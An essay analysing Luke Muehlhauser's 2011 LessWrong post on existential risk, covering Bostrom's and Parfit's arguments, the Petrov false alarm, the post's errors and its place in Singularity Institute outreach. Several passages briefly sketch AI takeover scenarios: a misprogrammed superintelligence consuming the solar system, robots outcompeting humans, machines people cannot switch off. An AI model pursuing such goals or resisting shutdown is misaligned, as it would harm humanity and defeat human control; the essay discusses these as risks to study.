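# Luke Muehlhauser's "Existential Risk" (2011)

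## The idea of existential risk before November 2011

"Existential Risk" is a short illustrated article that Luke Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, on 15 November 2011. It introduces general readers to the possibility that humanity will wipe itself out, and closes by suggesting that preventing this may be humanity's greatest moral imperative. Eight days earlier, Muehlhauser had become head of the Singularity Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The article treats AI as one of several dangers, alongside nuclear war, synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

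Most of the reasoning behind the post comes from two Oxford philosophers. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that killing everyone would be far worse than killing nearly everyone. Nick Bostrom defined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and a year later tried to estimate how much humanity stands to lose.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace worry about human extinction from Mary Shelley's plague novel *The Last Man* (1826) to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Most such warnings concerned a single cause. Isaac Asimov surveyed many possible catastrophes in a popular book in 1979, but the subject still had no agreed name or definition, and hardly any researchers.

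### Bostrom's definition and its four classes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be "endurable" or "terminal". Victims can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, but a terminal harm kills them or irreversibly damages the life they hoped to live. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom formally defines them as risks whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

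The definition covers some disasters that people survive, and it excludes some cases of human extinction. If humans gave way to successors who flourished, for example, *Homo sapiens* would be gone but no existential disaster would have occurred. Muehlhauser's post makes neither distinction and uses the term for human extinction.

Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes. A "bang" is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. For example, someone might engineer a virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills nearly everyone it infects. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a civilisation of beings with far greater capacities than ours. This could happen if industrial society collapsed after using up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild it.

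A "shriek" is a future in which posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagines a single human mind, copied into a computer, that keeps making itself smarter until it can impose its preferences on everyone else. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value, perhaps because competition rewards those who forgo play and other unproductive pursuits.

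AI appears in two of the classes. Bostrom lists eleven bangs in rough order of likelihood and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person in the process. The shrieks also include a flawed superintelligence that takes over and pursues mistaken goals. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to come early, because he thought that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help against other threats, above all nanotechnology.

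The ordering is speculative, and Bostrom offers it as a basis for discussion. It ranks the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down third, ahead of AI. The paper's best-known figure is also speculative. Bostrom's "subjective opinion" is that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He sets no time limit, and the figure covers all four classes, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

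The classes also depend on a view of what the future is for. By Bostrom's definition, a world of contented people who never advanced beyond the human condition would be a disaster, a crunch by "technological arrest". Beard and Torres accordingly place this early work in a first wave of the field, which they describe as transhumanist (in favour of using technology to transcend human limits) and techno-utopian. A reader who does not share that outlook can reject the idea that most crunches are disasters and still worry about the bangs.

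Bostrom treats existential risks as a separate category mainly because people normally learn to manage risks by trial and error, and they could not improve the safety rules after an existential disaster. Protection against such a disaster also benefits every country and all later generations, whoever pays for it, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risk. His practical rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He does not present the rule as absolute, since morality has other aims too.

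Existential risk is easily confused with "global catastrophic risk", which requires a minimum level of damage but does not require the damage to last. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a book with that title in 2008, and Baum's (2009) review gives their threshold as roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in losses. On the book's companion website, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, explained that an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not meet the threshold.

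A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could easily pass the threshold, but Bostrom denies that it would be an existential risk, because humanity as a whole would recover. Conversely, a stable world government that peacefully and permanently stopped all progress might kill nobody but would still be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Muehlhauser's post takes its moral argument from the last pages of Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, a long work on ethics and personal identity. Parfit asks the reader to weigh three possible outcomes against one another:

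1. The world stays at peace.
2. Nuclear war breaks out and 99% of the people alive die.
3. Nuclear war breaks out and everyone dies.

Everyone can agree that the list runs from best to worst, but Parfit asks which drop is larger. He thinks the drop from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills 100% is "very much greater" than the drop from peace to the war that kills 99%. He supposes that most people would think the opposite, and the death count supports them, since the drop from peace kills 99 times as many people.

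Parfit's reason is the future that survivors make possible. He writes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% of humanity lives through the war, its descendants may have nearly all of civilised history still ahead of them, whereas if nobody does, that history never happens. Parfit compares the whole of this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. The comparison is accurate, since five thousand years out of a billion corresponds to a little under half a second out of twenty-four hours.

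Parfit expected agreement from two groups who disagree about much else. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would point to the happiness that extinction would prevent. The other group cares little about that total and values what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": science, art and moral progress. They would point to the loss of the highest achievements in each, which probably lie in future centuries. Parfit thought moral philosophy without religion might have the furthest to go, because many people began studying it systematically only around 1960.

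Both groups assume that something can be bad even if nobody is there to suffer it. The people whom extinction prevents never exist, so they cannot miss the lives they would have had. On a "person-affecting" view of ethics, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the extra harm of the third outcome is only the deaths of the last 1%. Parfit (2017) was still arguing against such principles more than thirty years later, and pointed out that they imply it would not be wrong for everyone to choose to have no children and so end human history. He called the principles "deeply mistaken" but conceded that they are "not obviously mistaken", because we may well doubt that anything could be bad if it is bad for no one.

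Parfit also had no finished theory of how much extra lives are worth. Adding up happiness leads to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people who live very well. A few pages before the three outcomes, he admits that he has not found a solution to this problem or to several related ones. The appeal to ideal goods helps, since someone can want science and art to continue without believing that every additional happy person improves the world. But it does not answer the objection that losing these goods doesn't matter if nobody is left to enjoy them.

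The argument also assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild civilisation. Bostrom was less sure in 2002, and thought that a society thrown back to primitive conditions might never recover. If it didn't, the war that kills 99% would itself be an existential disaster, which Bostrom called a "crunch", and much of the difference between Parfit's second and third outcomes would disappear.

### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

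Parfit's argument concerned a billion years on Earth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) extends it to the rest of the universe. He starts from the idea that energy is going to waste everywhere in it while nobody is there to use it, and asks how many lives are lost with each moment of delay in settling space.

The estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, with about 10¹³ stars. If advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, then 10³⁸ simulated people could live there at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses that many potential lives. Bostrom gives the loss per second as about 10²⁹ lives. Dividing by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty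 in the assumptions. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gives an estimate that counts only biological humans, at ten billion per star. The loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives every second.

This looks like an argument for rushing technology forward. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, for total utilitarians at least, by comparing speed with safety. Let *T* be the number of years from now for which space could support a civilisation, and *p* the chance that humanity survives to settle it. Suppose each settled year is worth the same amount, *v*. Settling at once has an expected value of *p* × *v* × *T*. Now take a precaution that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point but costs *d* years of delay. The expected value becomes (*p* + 0.01) × *v* × (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

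*d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

If the future lasts a billion years and the precaution raises survival from 99% to certainty, the break-even delay is exactly ten million years. If it raises survival from 50% to 51%, the delay is nearly twenty million. Ten million years is therefore the shortest break-even delay for a one-percentage-point gain in a billion-year future, which fits the paper's phrase "over 10 million years". The paper says only that galaxies last billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. It does not assume a future of one billion years.

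The formula no longer contains *v*, the value of a settled year, so the enormous numbers of lives don't affect the comparison between speed and safety. That comparison depends on how long the future is and on the odds of reaching it. The numbers do matter for Bostrom's further claim that reducing existential risk outweighs almost every other good cause. He tells standard utilitarians to make reducing that risk their first four priorities.

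The argument depends largely on two assumptions. One is that welfare adds up, so a person's happiness does not count for less because many others are happy. The other is that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom says the conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future, but the comparison with delay is very sensitive to the kind of discounting. At a constant rate of 1% a year, the ten million years of delay shrink to one or two.

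Bostrom also acknowledges that, on a person-affecting view, extinction would cut some forty years from each of about six billion lives, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease but no longer a concern that outweighs all others. If there is even a small chance that people now alive could live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, the stakes for them become huge again. But the case for haste also becomes much stronger, because they could otherwise die of old age first.

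Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the value lost through delay. According to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, many writers use the phrase for the value lost through extinction. The entry suggests calling this second idea "astronomical stakes", and it is the idea that matters for Muehlhauser's post.

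### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute in 2011

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. According to its *Strategic Plan* (August 2011), its mission was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. The institute expected that machines would one day surpass people at designing AI and could then improve themselves repeatedly, in an "intelligence explosion", and that the outcome would depend on the goals they started with. Its central aim was to research how to build "Friendly AI", its name for a system whose goals would be stable and good for people. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew about a thousand people.

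Much of the audience for the idea of existential risk gathered on LessWrong. The institute counted more than 100,000 unique visitors to the site each month. Its users discussed rationality, probability, decision theory, cognitive science and catastrophic risks, and held meetups in London, New York and more than twenty other places. The institute listed the site among its key achievements and planned to recruit supporters there.

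Muehlhauser came to the institute as an intern in April 2011 and later said he had found it in bad shape. Michael Vassar was still president in August, when he signed the strategic plan. Muehlhauser became executive director on 7 November.

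## What the post says and how accurate it is

Muehlhauser labels the post a "basics" article for people new to the concept. Roughly a third of its about 1,200 words tell the story of Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces who, Muehlhauser writes, "saved the world" on 26 September 1983.

### From a Soviet bunker to a moral claim

Three weeks before that date, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner that they mistook for a spy plane. Petrov was covering another officer's shift in a secret bunker near Moscow, where a crew monitored satellites for signs of American missile launches. Just after midnight, the system reported five missiles, one after another. Protocol required Petrov to press a button to alert his superiors, who could then decide whether to retaliate. He thought for about a minute and correctly decided that the alarm was false.

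Muehlhauser then imagines the alternative, in which Soviet and American missiles pass each other over the Arctic and destroy most of the Northern Hemisphere. Petrov received a reprimand. He later drove a taxi and worked as a security guard. A small organisation in San Francisco gave him $1,000, and he spent half of it on a vacuum cleaner.

Muehlhauser takes the moral of the story from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. Tallinn spoke about Petrov at the 2011 Singularity Summit in New York, in a talk that MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists as "Balancing the trichotomy: individual vs. society vs. universe". In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Tallinn says that "it was not society that wrote history on that day" but Petrov. Tallinn argues that individuals and small groups with powerful technologies increasingly determine the future,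 and that society is bad at foreseeing and handling the consequences.

In the talk, Tallinn also sorted people into levels by what motivates them. In a LessWrong discussion, *Official Videos from the Singularity Summit*, one admirer of the talk wondered whether "Level 2" listeners would take offence at hearing that they pursue social status instead of the good of future society. Muehlhauser leaves out the levels but quotes Tallinn's advice that anyone who wants to maximise their impact should act like "a prudent investor" and look for underappreciated concerns with huge potential. Tallinn found the biggest pool of such concerns in existential risk.

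Muehlhauser then describes another nuclear false alarm, in 1995, and cites a warning from Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI may soon threaten humanity more than nuclear bombs do. To show that serious people are paying attention, he mentions books by Martin Rees and John Leslie, the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and two new research institutes. He doesn't mention that he runs one of them, the Singularity Institute. To show that governments are paying attention too, he cites NASA's search for large asteroids, an American nanotechnology programme and efforts at nuclear disarmament.

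Muehlhauser writes that most of the public remains unaware of all this, but that the subject may appeal to "social entrepreneurs" who decide by calculation. His examples are Tallinn and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, both among the institute's largest donors. To give the case that might persuade such people, he quotes Parfit on the billion years for which the Earth will stay habitable, and on the happiness, science, art and moral progress that extinction would prevent. Muehlhauser adds that humanity could spread through the galaxy. He concludes that reducing existential risk "may be the greatest moral imperative we have".

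### What the argument leaves out

Put as premises and a conclusion, the post runs roughly like this:

1. Humanity already has weapons that could wipe it out, and newer technologies may be more dangerous still.
2. Individuals and small groups increasingly control such technologies, and society handles them badly.
3. Few people work on the problem, so those who do can have an unusually large effect.
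4. Extinction would destroy a future far longer, and perhaps far better, than all of history so far.
5. Therefore, reducing the risk of extinction may be our greatest moral imperative.

Muehlhauser doesn't indicate how likely extinction is. Even if the problem is large and neglected, a reader deciding whether to act would need at least a rough probability and some reason to think that effort or money could lower it. He lists things that governments already do, such as tracking asteroids, but he recommends no further policy or research and doesn't ask the reader to do anything.

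Muehlhauser also puts no number on the stakes, apart from Parfit's billion years. He mentions the galaxy but none of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live beyond the Earth. The last paragraphs contain the idea on which the conclusion depends, but a reader could easily mistake them for a hopeful flourish.

The post mentions AI twice, in the list of technologies and in the description of the Singularity Institute, but never explains how AI could kill everyone. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which Muehlhauser cites, would have helped him do so. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares humans to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge formed, placental mammals from the north displaced nearly all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec argues that in a completely free market, superior robots would drive up the price of matter, energy and space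 until people could no longer afford to live. Joy also reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, about people who let machines make more and more decisions until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

Neither account matches the Singularity Institute's worry about the goals of a self-improving machine. But either would have shown the reader one way clever software could lead to extinction.

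Muehlhauser updates Joy's list of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy thought that these technologies differed from bombs because their products could copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies. This argument supports Tallinn's lesson about small groups much better than the Petrov story does, because Petrov had no powerful technology of his own. He was one officer in the kind of vast state system that Joy thought individuals would no longer need.

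The most damaging omission is Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Muehlhauser quotes Parfit's reasons but leaves out the comparison they were meant to support, so a reader can agree that nuclear war would be horrifying without seeing why preventing extinction deserves separate priority. The comparison would also have raised doubts about the Petrov example, because a war in 1983 would probably have left survivors.

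### Whether Petrov saved the world

One commenter amended the opening sentence to "Allegedly saved the world", citing a statement that Russia's mission to the United Nations issued in 2006, when Petrov came to New York to receive an award. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the mission denied that any one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. It said that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons on data from a single system, and that ground radars, satellites and intelligence reports would have to confirm one another.

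Another commenter did not believe this, since Russian officials had reason to lie. The Soviet Union had built the "Dead Hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. A user called hairyfigment added that frightened leaders might have made the wrong decision whatever the procedure was. Soviet leaders were frightened. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who was then head of the KGB and was leading the country by 1983, had backed a large intelligence operation to look for signs of an American first strike. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counterintelligence, later said the danger was that leaders would decide they had "better attack first".

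But critics with no stake in Moscow's reputation also dispute the heroic version. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button." He explains that launch alerts went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could neither stop nor approve a retaliatory strike. Above him were the command centres of the air defence forces, the general staff and the national leadership. If all of them had believed the alarm, the leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to send a launch order. They would have given the launch order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

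Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, is less certain that alerts bypassed Petrov, but it also believes that the Soviet Union planned to launch under attack and not on a warning alone. It still judges that the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. This judgment is hard to reconcile with that plan, unless fear would have made the leaders abandon it. Petrov correctly dismissed a false alarm at a very bad moment, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed it.

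Petrov also had better grounds for doubting the alarm than Muehlhauser suggests by writing that he "went with his gut". He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles, and the system reported only five. The satellite system was new and had a history of failures, and the ground radars detected nothing. Even the computer's top reliability rating made him suspicious, because he didn't think so high a rating could be justified under the conditions. He still put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He phoned his commanders and told them it was false, though a reader of the post might suppose he kept the alarm to himself.

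A commenter, youwouldntknowme, argued that if the Russian statement were true, the story would be about organisations that had learned to contain a dangerous technology, and people might do better to work on immediate problems and deal with new risks as they arose. Another commenter, timtyler, replied that risks and the means of controlling them had grown together, and that it wasn't obvious how the two balanced out. The post doesn't answer youwouldntknowme's objection, though Bostrom had done so in 2002 by arguing that nobody gets to learn from an existential disaster.

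Muehlhauser's other near miss is less well supported. He writes that in January 1995 Boris Yeltsin had the "nuclear suitcase" open in front of him after Russian radar mistook a weather rocket for an American missile, and that he "refused to press the red button". Norwegian and American scientists did launch a rocket, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, though the message may never have reached the radar crews. Yeltsin's role is much less clear. Chatham House found no agreement on when he became involved, and in one version officials staged the briefcase scene the next day to show that the armed forces were ready.

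### Smaller errors, and one that matters

The post calls Lawrence McDonald, who died on the Korean airliner, a senator, but he was a congressman. A commenter pointed this out, but Muehlhauser didn't correct it, though he fixed a broken link and an awkward paragraph opening after other comments. The post also says President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in response to the shooting, but Reagan had already used the phrase on 8 March 1983, almost six months earlier.

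The false alarm came from sunlight on high clouds, not on the Earth's surface. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* explains that the clouds could act as mirrors when they lined up with the satellite. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to cut out background sunlight, which made this kind of glare possible. Yudkowsky's *9/26 is Petrov Day* (2007), an earlier account also on LessWrong, gets all three details right.

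Muehlhauser calls Rees and Leslie "famous physicists", but Leslie is a philosopher. His claim that the United States has "given" nuclear weapons to five other countries is misleading, since American forces keep custody of the bombs they store in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. He also writes that each warhead in a 1983 war would have been more destructive than all the bombs of the Second World War combined. Those bombs totalled about two or three megatons, while most missile warheads in 1983 had yields well under one megaton. Only a few, such as the nine-megaton warhead on the American Titan II, exceeded the wartime total.

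The claim about Petrov's largest award seems to have been fair when Muehlhauser made it, but it soon went out of date. Petrov received the €25,000 Dresden Peace Prize in 2013, and the Future of Life Institute honoured him with a $50,000 award in 2018, a year after his death.

A mistake about nanotechnology does more harm to the argument. Muehlhauser writes that President Bush established the National Nanotechnology Initiative "to ensure the safe development" of tiny machines, which might otherwise multiply out of control. President Clinton actually launched the initiative in 2000, and Bush signed a law in 2003 that strengthened it. It mainly coordinates and promotes federal nanotechnology research. Responsible development is one of its goals, but it was not a defence against runaway machines. Without this example, the post has no case of a government acting against any of the new technologies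 on Joy's list, which weakens Muehlhauser's claim that governments are taking notice and strengthens Tallinn's point about neglect.

### Nuclear war and the end of humanity

The post's most contested claim is that there are enough nuclear weapons "to destroy the world several times over". Yudkowsky had already faced this objection in 2007, when he wrote that Petrov preferred "not to destroy the world". The first commenter asked whether he meant it literally. Another said that a nuclear war would be bad enough without the exaggeration, especially on a site that might soon discuss things that really could end the world. Yudkowsky replied, "Yes, fair enough." Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought a full-scale war would probably not have ended humanity or civilisation. Other readers later defended the phrase as ordinary speech, arguing that a smashed phone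 is destroyed even if someone could in principle repair it.

Four years later a commenter told Muehlhauser that there weren't enough weapons to destroy the world, "not by a long shot". A user called kilobug replied that this ignored fallout, poisoned water and nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. Carl Shulman, another commenter, answered with numbers from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They had asked participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answers included these:

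| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Shulman pointed out that the participants thought nuclear war ten times as likely to kill a billion people as to kill everyone. They thought AI equally likely to do either. If the medians reflect a consistent view, the participants expected any AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. They also thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Muehlhauser devotes about 40% of his post to nuclear weapons and a few words to AI.

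The figures deserve little confidence. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking them "with a grain of salt", partly because the results omit blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. When asked how many participants knew much about nuclear war, Shulman answered "a handful". People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also be unusually worried about them. Still, unlike the post, the survey gave explicit probabilities, including a median of 19% for extinction from all causes by 2100.

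Nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 60,000 warheads at the time of the Petrov incident to 12,500 in 2023, according to Prospect's *How to save humanity from extinction* (2023). The total has stayed near 12,000 since. But China is building up its forces quickly, which makes it harder to repeat the two-sided agreements of the past. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

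One commenter called the post "a good intro to human extinction" but objected to the word "existential". Bostrom had coined his term precisely to include subtler ways of losing the future, the commenter said, so Muehlhauser might as well not use it if he wasn't going to mention them. Another commenter argued that the focus on *Homo sapiens* was a kind of prejudice against other species, since humans might give way to posthuman successors without any disaster. A third, timtyler, replied that some people on the site were also worried about certain kinds of posthumans.

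Focusing on extinction is understandable, because it is easier to explain in a short introduction, but it leaves Muehlhauser without his best defence of the nuclear example. The commenter who had denied that nuclear weapons could destroy the world later edited the comment to concede that a nuclear war might permanently cripple humanity's potential, with or without extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, that is enough to make nuclear war an existential risk.

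## The post in the Singularity Institute's outreach, 2011 to 2014

Muehlhauser published the post on LessWrong, a site that his employer, the Singularity Institute, relied on for supporters. The institute's strategic plan of August 2011 described the rationality community as "a critical source of funding and talent". Staff were to recruit on LessWrong and keep the site active with "top-level posts" (full articles rather than comments). The institute also wanted more introductory material for its own website and closer ties with the "optimal philanthropy" movement, whose members tried to work out where a donation would do the most good.

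"Existential Risk" fits this plan well. It is a top-level post for newcomers, and its closing paragraphs address people who want to do good and who decide by calculation. Muehlhauser had started the plan as an intern and put more than 100 hours into it, as he wrote in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*. Still, no known source shows that the institute commissioned the post. The institute's monthly progress reports began with MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), just too late to cover the post. That report lists three other LessWrong articles by Muehlhauser among the month's work, so the staff apparently saw such writing as part of the job.

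Muehlhauser had announced his appointment as head of the institute on LessWrong eight days earlier, so regular readers could have known that he ran the organization he was describing. Newcomers would not have known this, or how recently the institute had received money from Tallinn, whose judgment Muehlhauser holds up as a model. According to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011), the October summit where Tallinn spoke about Petrov raised over $300,000, a third of it from Tallinn. Tallinn's gift would have covered more than a quarter of the institute's annual payroll. Muehlhauser disclosed that Tallinn and Thiel were among the institute's largest donors, but he should have added that he was in charge of spending their money.

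### What LessWrong readers made of it

The post has 34 points (votes for minus votes against) and 108 comments in the site's archive. The score was decent but not remarkable; "The curse of identity", which another user posted two days later, has 219 points. Many of the comments are about side issues. One long argument was about whether Muehlhauser could write "Singularity Institute" without "the". Louie Helm, the institute's director of development, explained that the staff had dropped the word on purpose.

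The pictures drew more useful criticism. The post opened with a dark image of the Earth and closed with an uncaptioned painting of a huge ring-shaped space habitat. The first commenter loved the painting but thought it out of place in a hard-nosed introduction for people who don't read science fiction. Others couldn't tell what it was, including a self-described transhumanist who guessed that it came from the *Halo* video games. NickiH, speaking as one of the "general people", still wasn't sure of its point after reading everyone's explanations.

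Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, defended the painting, saying it needed no explanation because it showed the world humanity would gain by avoiding extinction. He considered introducing people to that potential "one of the biggest tasks that we have", since otherwise they would be stuck with whatever was in front of their eyes. JoshuaZ replied that most people already struggle with the scale of existential risk and tend to change the subject, so adding an even larger and more controversial idea would only distract them.

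Anissimov was right that the argument needs the future, but Muehlhauser writes very little about it. The painting could not make up for this without a caption, and it confused even readers who liked science fiction. One reader, Randolf, did find the message obvious, with a threat at the top of the page and hope at the bottom. The artist, Richard Fraser, later wrote that he had intended no social comment. He was pleased to find his work there but asked Muehlhauser to request permission and print a credit next time.

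The quarrel reflected a disagreement about who the post was for. Commenters used a scale of "shock levels", which ranks people by how strange a future they can contemplate calmly. Gedusa assumed that Muehlhauser was writing for level 0, the widest possible audience. katydee doubted it because Muehlhauser introduces Tallinn as a "hacker", which people at that level would take to mean a criminal. katydee put asteroid strikes at level 2, nanotechnology at level 3 and an AI that rapidly improves itself at level 4. Nuclear war was the one danger that most people already understood. Gedusa thought a short article could probably convince ordinary readers that existential risk mattered, but not change what they gave to charity.

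Another commenter thought most general readers would give up at the sentence about Joy's warning. Someone suggested that Muehlhauser at least explain why things that copy themselves are more dangerous. Muehlhauser may have had a reason to keep AI brief. In the comments on the announcement of his appointment, he worried that people without enough background would penalise him "for sounding crazy". But he was talking about publishing the institute's strategy, and there is no evidence that he cut AI from the post for the same reason.

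One reader blamed the modest score on "lukeprog fatigue", after Muehlhauser's username, and thought the same article by anyone else would have done far better. Muehlhauser published five posts in the four days from 15 to 18 November. Another reader, wedrifid, thought a different author would have received fewer votes, since the post only slightly expanded a Petrov story that LessWrong had already published, republished and linked to every year. Kaj Sotala said he felt the fatigue and upvoted the post to correct for it.

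In 2013 another user wrote a companion piece, "Existential Risk II". The user liked Muehlhauser's article but thought it worked mostly as "a punch in the gut" for people who needed waking up, and left out nearly all the research. The new piece covered Bostrom's definition and four classes of existential risk, his point about trial and error, and Parfit's comparison between near-extinction and extinction. It also discussed why we see no sign of alien civilisations, including whether most of them destroy themselves. One reader joked that introductions do better with an emotional picture and that the cause needed an official cat. Another, who had long lurked on the site, found the piece very useful.

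The criticism of Muehlhauser is fair. "Existential Risk II" supplies most of the theory missing from his post, although its author also declined to estimate how likely extinction is.

### Muehlhauser's other introductions

The 2011 post was one of many introductions Muehlhauser wrote, and the others are mostly about AI. In *Why I write about the basics*, he explains that 80% of the benefit of rationality comes from 20% of the skills. He evidently liked to start with the basics on other subjects too.

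In August 2011 Muehlhauser launched IntelligenceExplosion.com, a single page about the intelligence explosion that the institute expected. MIRI's *New Intelligence Explosion Website* (2011) describes it as an easy introduction "for laymen and researchers alike". In *IntelligenceExplosion.com*, the LessWrong post announcing the page, Muehlhauser says he modelled it on pages Bostrom had made, including one about existential risk. He promised to keep it up to date and asked readers for corrections and further reading. Readers found the original animation of brains confusing and unprofessional, and a new image soon replaced it. One commenter pointed out that people easily grasp how an AI might improve itself, and that the hard part is conveying how far beyond Einstein it could end up. Muehlhauser later built a similar page about Friendly AI, announced in *New landing page website Friendly-AI.com*.

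His fullest popular account was *Facing the Singularity*, an online book he began in 2011. He wrote six chapters in December alone, on subjects such as what "intelligence" means and why human brains are bad at thinking about AI. By 2013, which he gives in *About* as the year of publication, he had renamed it *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. The preface, *My Own Story*, begins with the prediction that machines will surpass human abilities this century. Muehlhauser then recounts how he lost his Christian faith, started an atheist blog and found LessWrong in 2010. There he read a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good about machines that design better machines. It hit him "like a train", because he realised it followed from things he already believed. He left his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley to join the institute.

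He also addresses the suspicion that he had just swapped one epic mission to save humanity for another. He concedes that this is partly true, asks readers to take what he says "with a solid serving of salt", and tells them he is the institute's executive director. He is therefore much franker about himself in the preface than in the 2011 post.

Readers preferred the book's chatty style to Muehlhauser's formal one. In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, some worried that the conversion story would prompt the most common objection to such ideas, that they resemble a religion. Another complained that the front page didn't name the author. One reader finished the book thinking "woah, that's a big deal... but now what?", though it may still have been incomplete then.

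Muehlhauser tried to answer that question in November 2012 with *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* The guide starts where "Existential Risk" ends, by assuming that the reader already wants to prevent human extinction. It gives two reasons for putting AI first. Safe AI could help with every other existential risk, whereas solving the others would not make AI safe, and AI may well be the first such disaster to arrive. Muehlhauser then divides the possible work into three kinds:

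- Meta-work means gathering resources, for instance by earning money to give away, building a community or learning useful skills.
- Strategy work means finding out what would help, such as whether it would be safer to develop advanced AI sooner or later.
- Direct work means attacking the problem itself, through technical research on safe AI, for example, or through regulation.

Muehlhauser was much less sure about direct work than about the other two kinds of work. Under most headings he cites people who disagree, and he says researchers were still too uncertain to know which measures would help most. Among the meta-work he suggests writing "short primers on crucial topics", which also describes his own post from the year before. He warns people who do only meta-work that they may never do anything else, and advises them to give a small sum, perhaps $15 a month, to the other kinds.

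The guide has 63 points in the archive, almost twice as many as the post. In one comment, a high-school senior was torn between existential risk and global health. The student thought existential risk had far higher stakes and would feel like "an epic adventure", but that nobody could tell whether a donation had done any good. Health charities, the student thought, could estimate the cost of saving a life, and supporting them would be less embarrassing at dinner parties. Muehlhauser's 2011 post would not have helped this reader decide, because it doesn't compare existential risk with other causes.

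### From movement-building to research

The institute never seems to have treated "Existential Risk" as an important publication. Louie Helm (2011) still listed "a well-researched document making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy" among the institute's future plans in the end-of-year appeal for donations. The short biography in the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, which dates from his time as director, mentions his *Singularity FAQ* and *Facing the Singularity* but not the post.

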